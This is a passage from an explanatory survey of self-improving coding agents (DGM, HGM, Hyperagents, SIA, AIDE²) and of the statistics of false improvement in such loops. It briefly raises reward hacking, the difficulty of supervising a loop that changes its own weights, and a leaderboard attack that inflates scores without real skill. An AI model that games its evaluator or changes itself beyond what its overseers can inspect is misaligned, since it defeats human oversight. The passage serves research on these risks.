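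Transfer tests give better evidence that the edits were useful in general. The version evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the version evolved on Polyglot itself. The version evolved on Polyglot made a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The evolved agent also outperformed the starting agent when the model was replaced. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%.

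Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. When the original agent stayed unchanged and wrote all the edits, scores improved early and then levelled off. When DGM kept no archive and always edited the latest version, a bad edit made further progress harder. The archive was useful in the main run, where the ancestors of the best SWE-bench version included two that scored below their parents.

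The first of these comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems that DGM gets better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that a changing editor and a frozen one soon work on different agents, so such a comparison measures the value of letting the editor change over a whole run. To test whether a later editor is better than an earlier one, researchers have to give both the same starting code and budget.

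These early gains were large partly because the starting agents were so basic. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists newer systems alongside SICA and DGM. One of them, Live-SWE-agent, writes new tools while it works on a task, and it rose from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The systems use different models and sometimes different subsets of the benchmark, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but an agent that starts above 70% cannot gain 30 points.

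### When a version's own score misleads

SICA and DGM both treat a coding score as a proxy for skill at self-editing when they choose parents. The proxy is plausible because fixing a bug and changing an agent both involve reading code, finding the cause of a failure, and writing and testing a change.

An agent that edits itself has to work out which of its behaviors lower its score, whereas a benchmark task comes with a description of the problem. An edit can also raise the agent's current score but make its code harder to build on.

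Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a version's own score is a weak proxy for how well its descendants do. Using family trees from finished runs, they compared the scores that guide SICA and DGM with the best result among each version's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.28 for DGM's, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.38 respectively.

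A small invented example shows how this can mislead a search. Suppose the starting agent has two children, A and B, each of which has two children of its own, and every version has attempted ten tasks.

| Version | Parent | Own tasks solved | Solved by the version and all its descendants | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 4 of 10 | 36 of 70 | 0.51 |
| A | Start | 7 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 0.50 |
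| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| B | Start | 5 of 10 | 17 of 30 | 0.57 |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| B2 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

If SICA's rule used only benchmark scores, it would edit A a third time because A has solved seven tasks, more than any other version. But both earlier edits made A worse, while B improved both times it was edited.

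The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) uses the last column. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, a term that HGM takes from Julian Huxley. For a version *a*, the estimate is:

estimate(a) = tasks solved in a's clade / tasks attempted in a's clade

A drops to 0.50 and B rises to 0.57. B1 and B2 have no descendants yet, so HGM uses their own results as their estimates. Ten tasks are too little evidence for picking the highest estimate outright, so HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to edit. For each version, it draws a random number from a distribution that is centred near the estimate and is narrower the more tasks the clade has attempted. It then edits the version with the highest draw. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

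HGM also separates testing from editing. DGM tests every new version on at least ten tasks straight away, whereas HGM tests versions on one task at a time, mostly choosing those that have done well, and can drop a version after a few failures. HGM creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 versions.

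The clade estimate predicted the best descendant much better than the other measures did, with correlations of 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant because including it would have revealed the answer. These correlations give more weight to versions that were tested more. Without that weighting, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench narrows, with a correlation of 0.51 against SICA's 0.44, but its lead on Polyglot grows.

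The three systems then started from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had a budget of 800 tests. SICA reached 30 tasks, DGM 32 and HGM 34. SICA's run broke down before the halfway point because its prompts outgrew the model's context window. HGM's two-task lead over DGM is weak evidence that its search is better. It more clearly saved computation, using 517 processor-hours to DGM's 1,231, partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel.

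A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks that the search had never used, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. SWE-agent, the best officially checked agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. The difference is one task, so Wang and colleagues' description of their agent as "human-level" is fair for this benchmark and model.

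They also proved that a search with the true value of each clade could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine, provided that tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and only the final agent matters. HGM has only an estimate of that value.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

HGM chooses parents more carefully, but it still relies on coding tasks to evaluate agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the assumption that agents that get better at their task also get better at modifying themselves. They give the example of a poetry-writing agent, which would not get better at editing its own code by writing better poems. DGM also never improves the handwritten step that turns benchmark logs into a proposal for the next feature. That step, designed for coding, works badly on other tasks.

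A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can see the code, earlier versions and their results, and the number of iterations left. It may change anything in the program, including its own instructions, so it can rewrite the procedure that will produce the next version. The model, the tasks and the evaluator stay fixed. The system also keeps DGM's archive and, in the main experiments, a handwritten rule for choosing parents.

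On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM with hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original DGM's. The more important tests were outside coding. In the first, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out test the agent had to write a new function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the held-out tasks over five runs of each search.

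| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement in reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that the model could already review papers to some extent. The existing reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better comparison, and it lies inside the 95% confidence interval for hyperagents, 0.590 to 0.750. The lead over the adapted DGM is not statistically significant on either task. Hyperagents did, however, match a system that people had customized,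 without needing that customization.

On the robot task, hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, which gets its body higher than standing does. The adapted DGM often wrote ones that only made it stand tall.

Hyperagents used some edits to the meta agent to add code for tracking scores across versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one memory entry, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced but less accurate, and the next edit should combine the two.

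To test whether such changes made the meta agents better at improving task agents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to improve the original task agent. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run, while the evolved ones reached 0.620. When they instead paired the evolved task agent with the original meta agent, the result was 0.100. Meta agents from the adapted DGM produced no improvement on this task.

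This is close to the comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for, since both editors start from the same task agent and get the same number of attempts. It is the best evidence among these systems that a loop improved its own method of improvement. But the original task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so the evolved meta agents may have partly learned how to get an agent to answer in a usable form. The advantage also faded in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents scored 0.640 and runs that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that is not significant.

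Most versions that hyperagents produce are still poor. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a follow-up, adds a model that predicts a change's effect before the agent makes it. In its coding runs, new versions solved an average of 29.5% of the ten preliminary tasks, up from 17.0%, and 45% of versions were good enough for a full evaluation, up from 5%.

### Changing the weights as well

None of these systems change the model, so they can only make better use of the model's existing capabilities. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model. A "feedback agent" running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full log of each attempt, then either rewrites a second agent's harness or trains that agent's model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, by reinforcement learning. The feedback agent also picks the training algorithm, and the training adjusts a small set of added weights (LoRA). The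 score that guides both actions stays fixed. On all three test tasks, the feedback agent edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

| Task and measure | First harness | Best earlier result | Harness edits only | Harness edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Graphics-processor code, speed score | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
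| Cleaning up gene-activity data, quality score | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The first task is to read the facts of a criminal case and choose among 191 charges. In its harness edits, the agent built a conventional text classifier and tuned its settings. Training then made the model better at writing such classifiers, but the reward was each classifier's accuracy on the test cases. Because the test set helped produce the 70.1% result, that figure does not show how well the system would do on new cases.

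In the second task, the agent writes code for an operation in AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. Editing the harness hardly helped, but training cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds, compared with 1,161 for the best earlier code. Overfitting matters less here because the code itself is the product, as long as it computes the right answer.

The third task is to fill in missing measurements of gene activity in single cells. Harness edits adjusted the settings of an existing method and roughly matched its published score. After the first round of training, the model added two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since the data are counts. Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives the model knowledge of a subject that no prompt or harness could supply. This example shows that this harness search missed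 those two lines, but it doesn't support such a strong claim, because a person could have put them in the harness.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the weights. Training came after the harness edits and used additional compute, and the experiment didn't include a version with training alone or one that spent the same extra compute on more harness edits. The improvement on the GPU code is so large that more harness edits seem unlikely to have matched it, but they might have matched the improvement on the gene data.

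SIA lets a loop change more, but it is less self-referential than hyperagents. Its feedback agent improves a different agent, while the feedback agent's own weights and its way of choosing between the two actions stay fixed during a run. Hebbar and colleagues leave training that choice to future work. Other researchers have since combined the two methods, for example in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026).

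Training the model also makes the loop harder to supervise, because people cannot read a change to the weights as they can an edit to the harness. Robeyns and colleagues, whose own safeguards rely on people watching what the agent does, wrote that observation alone would clearly be inadequate for a system that also updated its weights. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the model may settle on a combination that scores well but fails as soon as either changes, because both are optimized against the same fixed evaluator and each adapts to the other.

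## The AIDE² run: eight days of an agent being rewritten

AIDE² changes only the harness. Its main difference from STOP, SICA and DGM is that it grades each version on research, by how far the version can raise a score on a fixed budget, rather than on puzzles or software bugs. Weco AI announced the run on 14 July 2026 as "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement" (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026), and the full paper followed in September.

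### The outer loop

An agent's grade g(a) is its average private score over a fixed set of tasks, called the selection benchmark. The loop runs each task several times and averages the results to reduce noise.

Since an agent is itself code, the step from one agent to the next can have the same form as the step from one script to the next. Srikanth and colleagues write it as:

aₖ = a_out(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁; g(a₀), …, g(aₖ₋₁))

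Here a_out is the agent that does the rewriting. It reads the earlier agents and their grades, then edits the incumbent to produce aₖ. After the new agent has its grade, the incumbent is:

a\*ₖ = argmax g(a), over a₀, …, aₖ

A rewrite replaces the incumbent only if it gets a higher grade with the same budget per task. This is autoresearch's rule applied to agents. A version that scores below the incumbent never becomes a parent, whereas DGM's archive allows it.

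Because a_out receives every grade, its rewrites could overfit to the selection benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues therefore chose varied tasks, so that general mechanisms would score better than tricks, and tested the finished agents on other benchmarks.

### A fixed agent did the rewriting

The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a stripped-down version of AIDE. It keeps the draft, debug and improve steps and the greedy rule of building on the best solution. Srikanth and colleagues removed the parts specific to machine learning because the agent would face other kinds of work too.

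A different agent, Weco's production research agent, served as a_out. The company's engineers had developed it over two years, and it has broadly the same design as AIDE₀. It made every proposal in the run, and none of the agents it produced edited a successor. The run is recursive only in that each accepted rewrite became the code that the next step edited. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues let one of the new agents do the rewriting, but the results were inconclusive.

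The human-built agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and every inner agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Testing a proposal cost far more than writing it, so it made sense to use the expensive model only to write proposals. Gemini 3 Flash also matched or slightly outperformed the more expensive models on the selection tasks at the budgets Weco had set, probably because cheaper calls left money for more experiments.

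The selection benchmark covered three kinds of tasks. In machine-learning engineering, the agent trains a model to do well on some measure, as in the running example. In heuristic algorithm engineering, it works on combinatorial problems like those in programming contests and makes progress by trying better algorithms and rules of thumb. In harness engineering, it improves another agent's prompts, memory and feedback loops, which is a small version of what a_out does.

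### Ninety-nine proposals, seven accepted

The run produced 99 proposals in eight days, about one every two hours. Some crashed and received no grade. Seven beat the incumbent, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and raised its grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent doing the rewriting scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so the incumbent started 0.046 below it and finished 0.029 above it.

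Two rewrites succeeded in the first six steps, the next success took another 22 steps, and the last 14 proposals all failed. The accepted rewrites raised the score by only 0.011 on average, small enough for noise in the grades to be a concern. Bad edits could lower the score by much more than good edits raised it. For example, one early candidate scored 0.565.

Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the graded proposals that AIDE² rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A loop that selected proposals by that score could have accepted them.

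The other two runs followed the same protocol and accepted two and four rewrites. All three runs made repeated progress, which is encouraging. However, Srikanth and colleagues took the agents for their held-out tests from the run with the most accepted rewrites, so those tests may overstate what eight days of this procedure usually produce.

### How the final agent searches

Each agent is named after the step that produced it, so the final incumbent is AIDE₈₅. It differs most visibly from AIDE₀ in its search policy. Under AIDE₀'s greedy rule, nearly all of the first 60 solutions to one contest problem descended from a single draft.

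AIDE₈₅ writes each draft under one of five strategies, labeled in its code as conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist and robust simple. Each later version inherits its parent's label. At every step, the agent picks a strategy, then improves the best solution with that label. It makes 70% of these choices with UCB1, a bandit formula that adds a bonus for options tried less often. It makes the other 30% at random, giving better odds to strategies with higher best scores.

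Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also forks, which means it takes the best solution so far and improves it under a different strategy. Suppose that in the running example a series of conservative edits has reached a loss of 3.44 and then stalled. More edits of the same kind will probably gain little, while a fresh draft would throw away the progress so far. When it forks, AIDE₈₅ gives the model the 3.44 script with instructions for, say, an aggressive rewrite. Ordinary refinement can continue between forks.

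AIRA also uses a UCB-style bonus, but it finished last in the FML-bench comparison of six agents. The difference may lie in what the bonus applies to. A search tree gains a new solution with every experiment, so a bonus for neglected solutions keeps directing experiments to new candidates. AIDE²'s outer loop, which used greedy search, found an alternative to greedy search that applies the bonus to five strategies, few enough to try within a handful of steps. Srikanth and colleagues argue that choosing among strategies lets the agent control the variety of its approaches as well as which solution it refines.

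### Shorter prompts and a memory for errors

AIDE₀ puts every earlier attempt, with its code and output, into each drafting and improvement prompt. If each attempt adds *c* tokens, step *i* reads about *c·i* tokens, and *n* steps together read:

c · (1 + 2 + … + n) = c · n(n + 1) / 2

If the agent instead reads a summary as long as *m* attempts, the total is *c·m·n*. With 100 steps and a summary as long as five attempts, the total falls from 5,050*c* to 500*c*. Tokens count against the budget, so reading fewer leaves room for more experiments.

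AIDE₈₅ works this way. Its drafting and improvement prompts contain a compact summary of the original code and a few recent candidates. By the end of a run, AIDE₀'s prompts were typically 7 times as long as AIDE₈₅'s on MLE-Bench's data-science competitions, and about 50 times as long on two other benchmarks. AIDE₀ stops altogether when its prompt outgrows the model's context window, a failure that also affected SICA in the comparison with HGM. Shorter prompts prevent this.

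A short summary can leave out an old error that the agent is about to repeat. AIDE₈₅ therefore keeps a memory of failures and adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts, but only when at least 15% of the candidates in a run have had bugs. AIDE₈₅ also gained some safeguards against misleading scores, which are relevant to reward hacking.

Part of the gain in memory recovered something that people had already built. The original AIDE summarized its earlier attempts, while the stripped-down AIDE₀ read the full history. But AIDE₈₅ went further than Weco's engineers had. On three of the four held-out benchmarks, the evolved agents' prompts ended up 2.6 to 5.7 times shorter than the human-built agent's, and on the fourth they were at least 13 times shorter.

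Although people can read every line of the evolved harness, Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which components produce the gains, and some of the code may be left over from earlier steps and unused. They add that the evolved agents' complexity makes them harder to fit into a production system.

### Ideas that did not survive

The rejected proposals include many standard techniques from optimization and machine learning. The table gives examples from all three runs.

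| Proposal | Grade | Difference from the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Let a model judge candidates in pairs and keep the winners | 0.654 | −0.090 |
| Adapt the exploration bonus to the variance of the scores | 0.674 | −0.080 |
| Decide at intervals whether to refine or restart | 0.666 | −0.078 |
| Explore more when progress stalls | 0.704 | −0.040 |
| Take a majority vote before submitting (best of three variants) | 0.723 | −0.031 |
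| Keep separate populations that exchange solutions | 0.685 | −0.021 |
| Tune the exploration rate or reduce it over time | 0.748 | −0.006 |
| Use the results of descendants when choosing a solution to edit | 0.7497 | −0.004 |

Several of these seem to have failed because of their cost. A tournament judged by a model needs extra calls for its comparisons. The outer agent repeatedly noted in its analyses that combining the answers of several model calls used money that could have paid for more search steps. A technique that works well with unlimited experiments can easily lose on a budget of five dollars a run.

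Exploring more when progress stalls has a similar purpose to forking, yet it lowered the grade by 0.040. Implementation details clearly matter, so the table is poor evidence against a whole family of methods. Most rows represent one attempt, written by one agent and added to one incumbent. For instance, the separate populations resemble OpenEvolve's islands, but they were compared with an incumbent that scored only 0.706, barely above where the main run started.

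The last two rows hardly count as failures, since Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. Using descendants' results is close to the idea behind HGM, but applied to solutions instead of agents. This test doesn't show whether it helps.

### The held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues compared four agents on four other benchmarks to test whether the gains extended beyond the selection benchmark. The agents were AIDE₀, the final AIDE₈₅, the human-built agent, and AIDE₄₇, the incumbent halfway through the run.

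| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Runs per task | Main limit per run | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimization problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 | $5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| MLE-Bench | Data-science competitions | 22 | 3 | $5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| FML-Bench | Machine-learning research code | 18 | 3 | 100 steps | GPT-5.4 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a weather model | 1 | 3 | $15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

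The first three resemble task families in the selection benchmark but share no tasks with it. Weather forecasting was new. No held-out benchmark covered the third family, harness engineering. In the results below, higher is better and the figure after each ± is one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench, contest performance | MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | FML-Bench, improvement (%) | WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill |
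|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ beat its starting version on every benchmark, which is good evidence that the loop did more than fit the tasks it used for selection. Its advantage over the human-built agent is much less consistent.

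It is clearest on ALE-Bench, whose problems come from contests run by the Japanese site AtCoder. AI agents already do well in such contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's own agent came 21st among more than 1,000 human entrants in one of them in May 2025. AIDE₈₅ leads the human-built agent by 279 points. The standard error of that lead is √(9² + 35²), or about 36. The lead is nearly eight times as large, so luck in the runs cannot explain it.

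But the human-built agent is a weak baseline on this benchmark. It scored 1511 and AIDE₀ scored 1536, a difference well within the error, so two years of engineering had produced no measurable advantage over the stripped-down starting agent on these problems. AIDE₈₅'s 279-point lead over the human-built agent is therefore little more evidence of improvement than its 254-point gain over AIDE₀. Shorter prompts cannot fully explain AIDE₈₅'s success here, because the human-built agent's prompts were already much shorter than AIDE₀'s and it did no better.

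AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent are tied on FML-Bench, at 19.9% and 19.6%. FML-Bench is also the only benchmark on which Srikanth and colleagues compared the human-built agent with other developers' agents. The human-built agent scored above all six, though the margins between the leaders were small relative to the error. The comparison therefore shows that the human-built agent is a strong baseline on the one benchmark where AIDE₈₅ did not beat it.

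In the original FML-bench study, with the same model and number of experiments, autoresearch scored 19.2% and the original AIDE scored 17.8%. AIDE₀ scored 15.0%, so it was weaker than the agent Weco had derived it from, and some of the later gain recovered that loss. After eight days of rewriting, the agent was about level with autoresearch, the simplest design in that study. AdaptiveSearch scored 20.8%, but Srikanth and colleagues left it out because its developers had introduced it together with the benchmark.

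FML-Bench limits the number of steps, whereas the other three benchmarks mainly limit spending. Shorter prompts therefore don't allow more experiments on FML-Bench, which may be one reason AIDE₈₅'s lead disappears there. AIDE₀ still did worse than the others, partly because five of its 54 runs ended early when the prompt exceeded the context window.

On MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ leads the human-built agent by 0.014, about equal to the standard error of the difference (0.013). AIDE₄₇'s lead is more convincing, at 0.022 with a standard error of 0.009, but quoting only that result would mean choosing the better of two agents after seeing their scores. Both evolved agents clearly beat AIDE₀, but so does the human-built agent.

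### One weather problem

The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a dynamical core, the part of a weather model that calculates how the air moves. The evaluator compares forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead with a reconstruction of the actual weather. It scores four quantities, including temperature near the ground and air pressure at sea level, and measures skill relative to a forecast that assumes the weather won't change. The gain is large, but it is the improvement over the unmodified core, so it doesn't mean that the modified core would compete with the best weather models.

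AIDE₈₅ gained 0.793 and the human-built agent gained 0.404, each averaged over three runs on a single task. Both evolved agents made the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in every run, with almost identical gains. The human-built agent and AIDE₀ each found a comparable solution in at most one run. The averages therefore mostly reflect how often each agent found this kind of solution.

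Suppose the human-built agent found the idea in one of its three runs and AIDE₈₅ found it in all three. If both agents were equally likely to find it, there would still be a one-in-five chance that all of AIDE₈₅'s runs were among the four successes. Pooling the two evolved agents and comparing them with the other two, assuming one success for each of those, lowers that chance to about 1 in 33. The evolved agents are probably more reliable on this problem. Srikanth and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the rewrites improve optimization in unfamiliar scientific fields, which is plausible, but one problem isn't enough to establish it.

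### Halfway and final versions

Most of the held-out gains were already present in AIDE₄₇. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, raised the grade on the selection benchmark, but they clearly improved only one score outside it, ALE-Bench, which rose from 1713 to 1790. The other three scores barely changed, and two fell slightly. Srikanth and colleagues expected some unevenness because the grade averages over very different tasks, so a rewrite can raise it by helping with only one kind.

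The standard errors may also understate the uncertainty in these comparisons. On ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, they are so small that they appear to reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. A different set of ten contest problems could change the scores by more than these standard errors.

The comparison is also between two agents from the same company. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Zhengyao Jiang, Weco's chief executive, presents AIDE as the company's research agent, on a platform that supports work from fraud detection to code for graphics processors. Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, Weco's chief technology officer, both co-authored the AIDE² paper. Weco had good reason to build a strong production agent and could run it properly. But the claim that eight days of automated work beat two years of human work depends on how good the human work was, and the ALE-Bench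 results suggest that its benefits were uneven.

### The same harness with other models

The run used Gemini 3 Flash for all its grading, so its edits to the harness might suit that model but not others. The gains on FML-Bench and WeatherBench 2 are evidence against this, since the agents used other models there. To test this more directly, Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench with three models: Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The last two are much more expensive, so they raised the budget to $20 per run.

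On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ outperformed AIDE₀ with all three models. Gemini 3 Flash with the evolved harness scored 1858 ± 22, slightly above Fable 5 with the starting harness at 1796 ± 24. Both had the same dollar budget, so the cheaper model could make more calls, and the result does not mean that a good harness makes a weak model as capable as a strong one. AIDE₀ was also at a disadvantage at the larger budget because 48 of its 300 runs hit the context limit and stopped early. The harness still had a larger effect than the budget. With Gemini 3 Flash, replacing AIDE₀ with AIDE₈₅ at $5 added 254 points, while raising AIDE₈₅'s budget from $5 to $20 added 68.

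On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller. Fable 5 was the strongest model there, and its scores with the two harnesses were within one standard error of each other. Srikanth and colleagues count this as transfer across all three models, which is generous. Fable 5 may need less help from a harness on these competitions, or the competitions may leave it little room to improve.

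## How luck can pass for improvement

AIDE² accepts a rewritten agent whenever its grade is higher than the current agent's. But grading the same agent twice gives two different numbers, so keeping the highest of many grades overstates progress, even if no agent cheats.

### The best of 99 equal candidates

Write the observed grade of an agent *a* as:

ĝ(a) = q(a) + ε

Here q(a) is the agent's true quality, meaning the average grade it would get over endless repetitions, and ε is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If an agent is picked before grading, its grade is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of many grades is usually too high, because a large positive ε helps an agent reach the top.

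Suppose a loop grades 99 rewrites that are all exactly as good as the original agent. If the noise in the grades is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest grade will on average be about 2.5σ above the true value. The gap is about 1.5σ for ten rewrites and 3.2σ for a thousand. Srikanth and colleagues remark that differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs, which suggests trying a σ of 0.010. The best of the 99 would then appear to have gained about 0.025 even though nothing had improved. For luck alone to explain the whole rise of 0.075 in the main AIDE² run, σ would have to be about 0.030.

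The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than the size of the rise. If all candidates are equally good, the *k*th rewrite sets a new record with probability 1/(k + 1), since each of the k + 1 grades so far is equally likely to be the highest. Over 99 rewrites, luck would produce an average of 4.2 false improvements, and about one run in nine would have seven or more. AIDE²'s other two runs accepted two and four, which is roughly what luck would produce. But lucky records should become rarer as a run goes on, and the main run had five from step 25 onwards, where luck would produce an average of 1.4. Together with the results on held-out benchmarks, this makes pure luck an unlikely explanation for that run.

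Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of *s*, and their noise is independent, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is:

s² / (s² + σ²)

With *s* at 0.005 and σ at 0.010, only a fifth of the lead is real. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive a version of this formula and compare it with real loops, in which small language models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. After up to 20 rounds, Hu and Tang tested the result on 600 other questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the loop's final score overstated the model's accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it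 overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

The problem was worst where little remained to improve. In one experiment, the loops started from an already good instruction and used 16 questions for selection. The reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the held-out questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

### Where the noise comes from

Srikanth and colleagues identify two sources of noise in a grade. The inner agent's search takes a different path with each random seed, and the score of a finished solution can itself vary. If the agent runs *m* times on a task and the evaluator scores each solution *r* times, the variance of the average is:

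σ²_search / m + σ²_score / (m · r)

Scoring the same solutions again takes little compute, but it reduces only the second term, so it helps little when most of the variation comes from the search. For example, rescoring could not have helped the human-built agent on the weather task, because most of its searches missed the good solution.

The choice of tasks is a third source of error, and more runs don't reduce it. If a rewrite happens to suit the problems in the selection benchmark but does worse on others, only testing it on new problems can show this.

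### One false acceptance misleads the steps after it

An invented example shows what happens when a lucky rewrite becomes the incumbent:

| Agent | True quality | Observed grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.740 | 0.740 | |
| Rewrite A | 0.735 | 0.755 | Accept |
| Rewrite B, an edit of A | 0.748 | 0.750 | Reject |

The loop replaces the incumbent with A, a slightly worse agent. Later rewrites must start from A's code and beat a grade that is 0.020 too high. The loop also discards B, the best of the three agents. In the algorithm that Srikanth and colleagues publish, AIDE² grades each agent once, so an inflated grade stands until another rewrite exceeds it. They warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the search that follows.

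Hu and Tang call the effect of the inflated grade lock-in. Their loops behaved in a way consistent with lock-in, though Hu and Tang did not isolate it as the cause. Lock-in also protects the loop, because a bar that is too high keeps out harmful rewrites as well as good ones. Drawing new questions every round removes the bar, but then a loop whose proposals are all slightly harmful can get worse while every accepted change looks like a gain. A rewrite that is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the noise in their comparison will still win 16% of the time, and when it wins it will look better by half a standard deviation on average.

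False acceptances are common. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested prompt-editing loops in which no real improvement was available. The usual rule of keeping any change that scored better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72% to 100% of them were not improvements on a larger test. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in exploratory runs, but not in their preregistered runs. The evidence that false acceptances happen is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do lasting damage.

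### How a private score wears out

Each grade that the rewriting agent reads reveals a little about the selection benchmark, and the next rewrite can make use of it.

Statisticians study this problem under the name of adaptive data analysis. Take *k* candidates that someone fixed before seeing any scores, and score each one between 0 and 1 on *n* independent examples. The chance that any of the scores is off by more than *e* is at most:

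2k · exp(−2e²n)

The likely error therefore grows only as √(log k / n). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes it about 1.4 times as large.

This bound fails when later candidates depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. The attacker submits *k* lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for every question. The attacker knows nothing about the subject, but the combined list beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows as √(k/n). With this attack, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error by ten.

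An honest analyst can get the same result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 variables unrelated to the label they were supposed to predict. Their analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training data and a holdout set, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although its accuracy on new data could only be 50%.

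Blum and Hardt propose a remedy called the Ladder, which tells contestants less. Write Lₜ for the loss of submission *t* and Rₜ for the number that the leaderboard returns:

Rₜ = Lₜ (rounded) if Lₜ < Rₜ₋₁ − η; otherwise Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁

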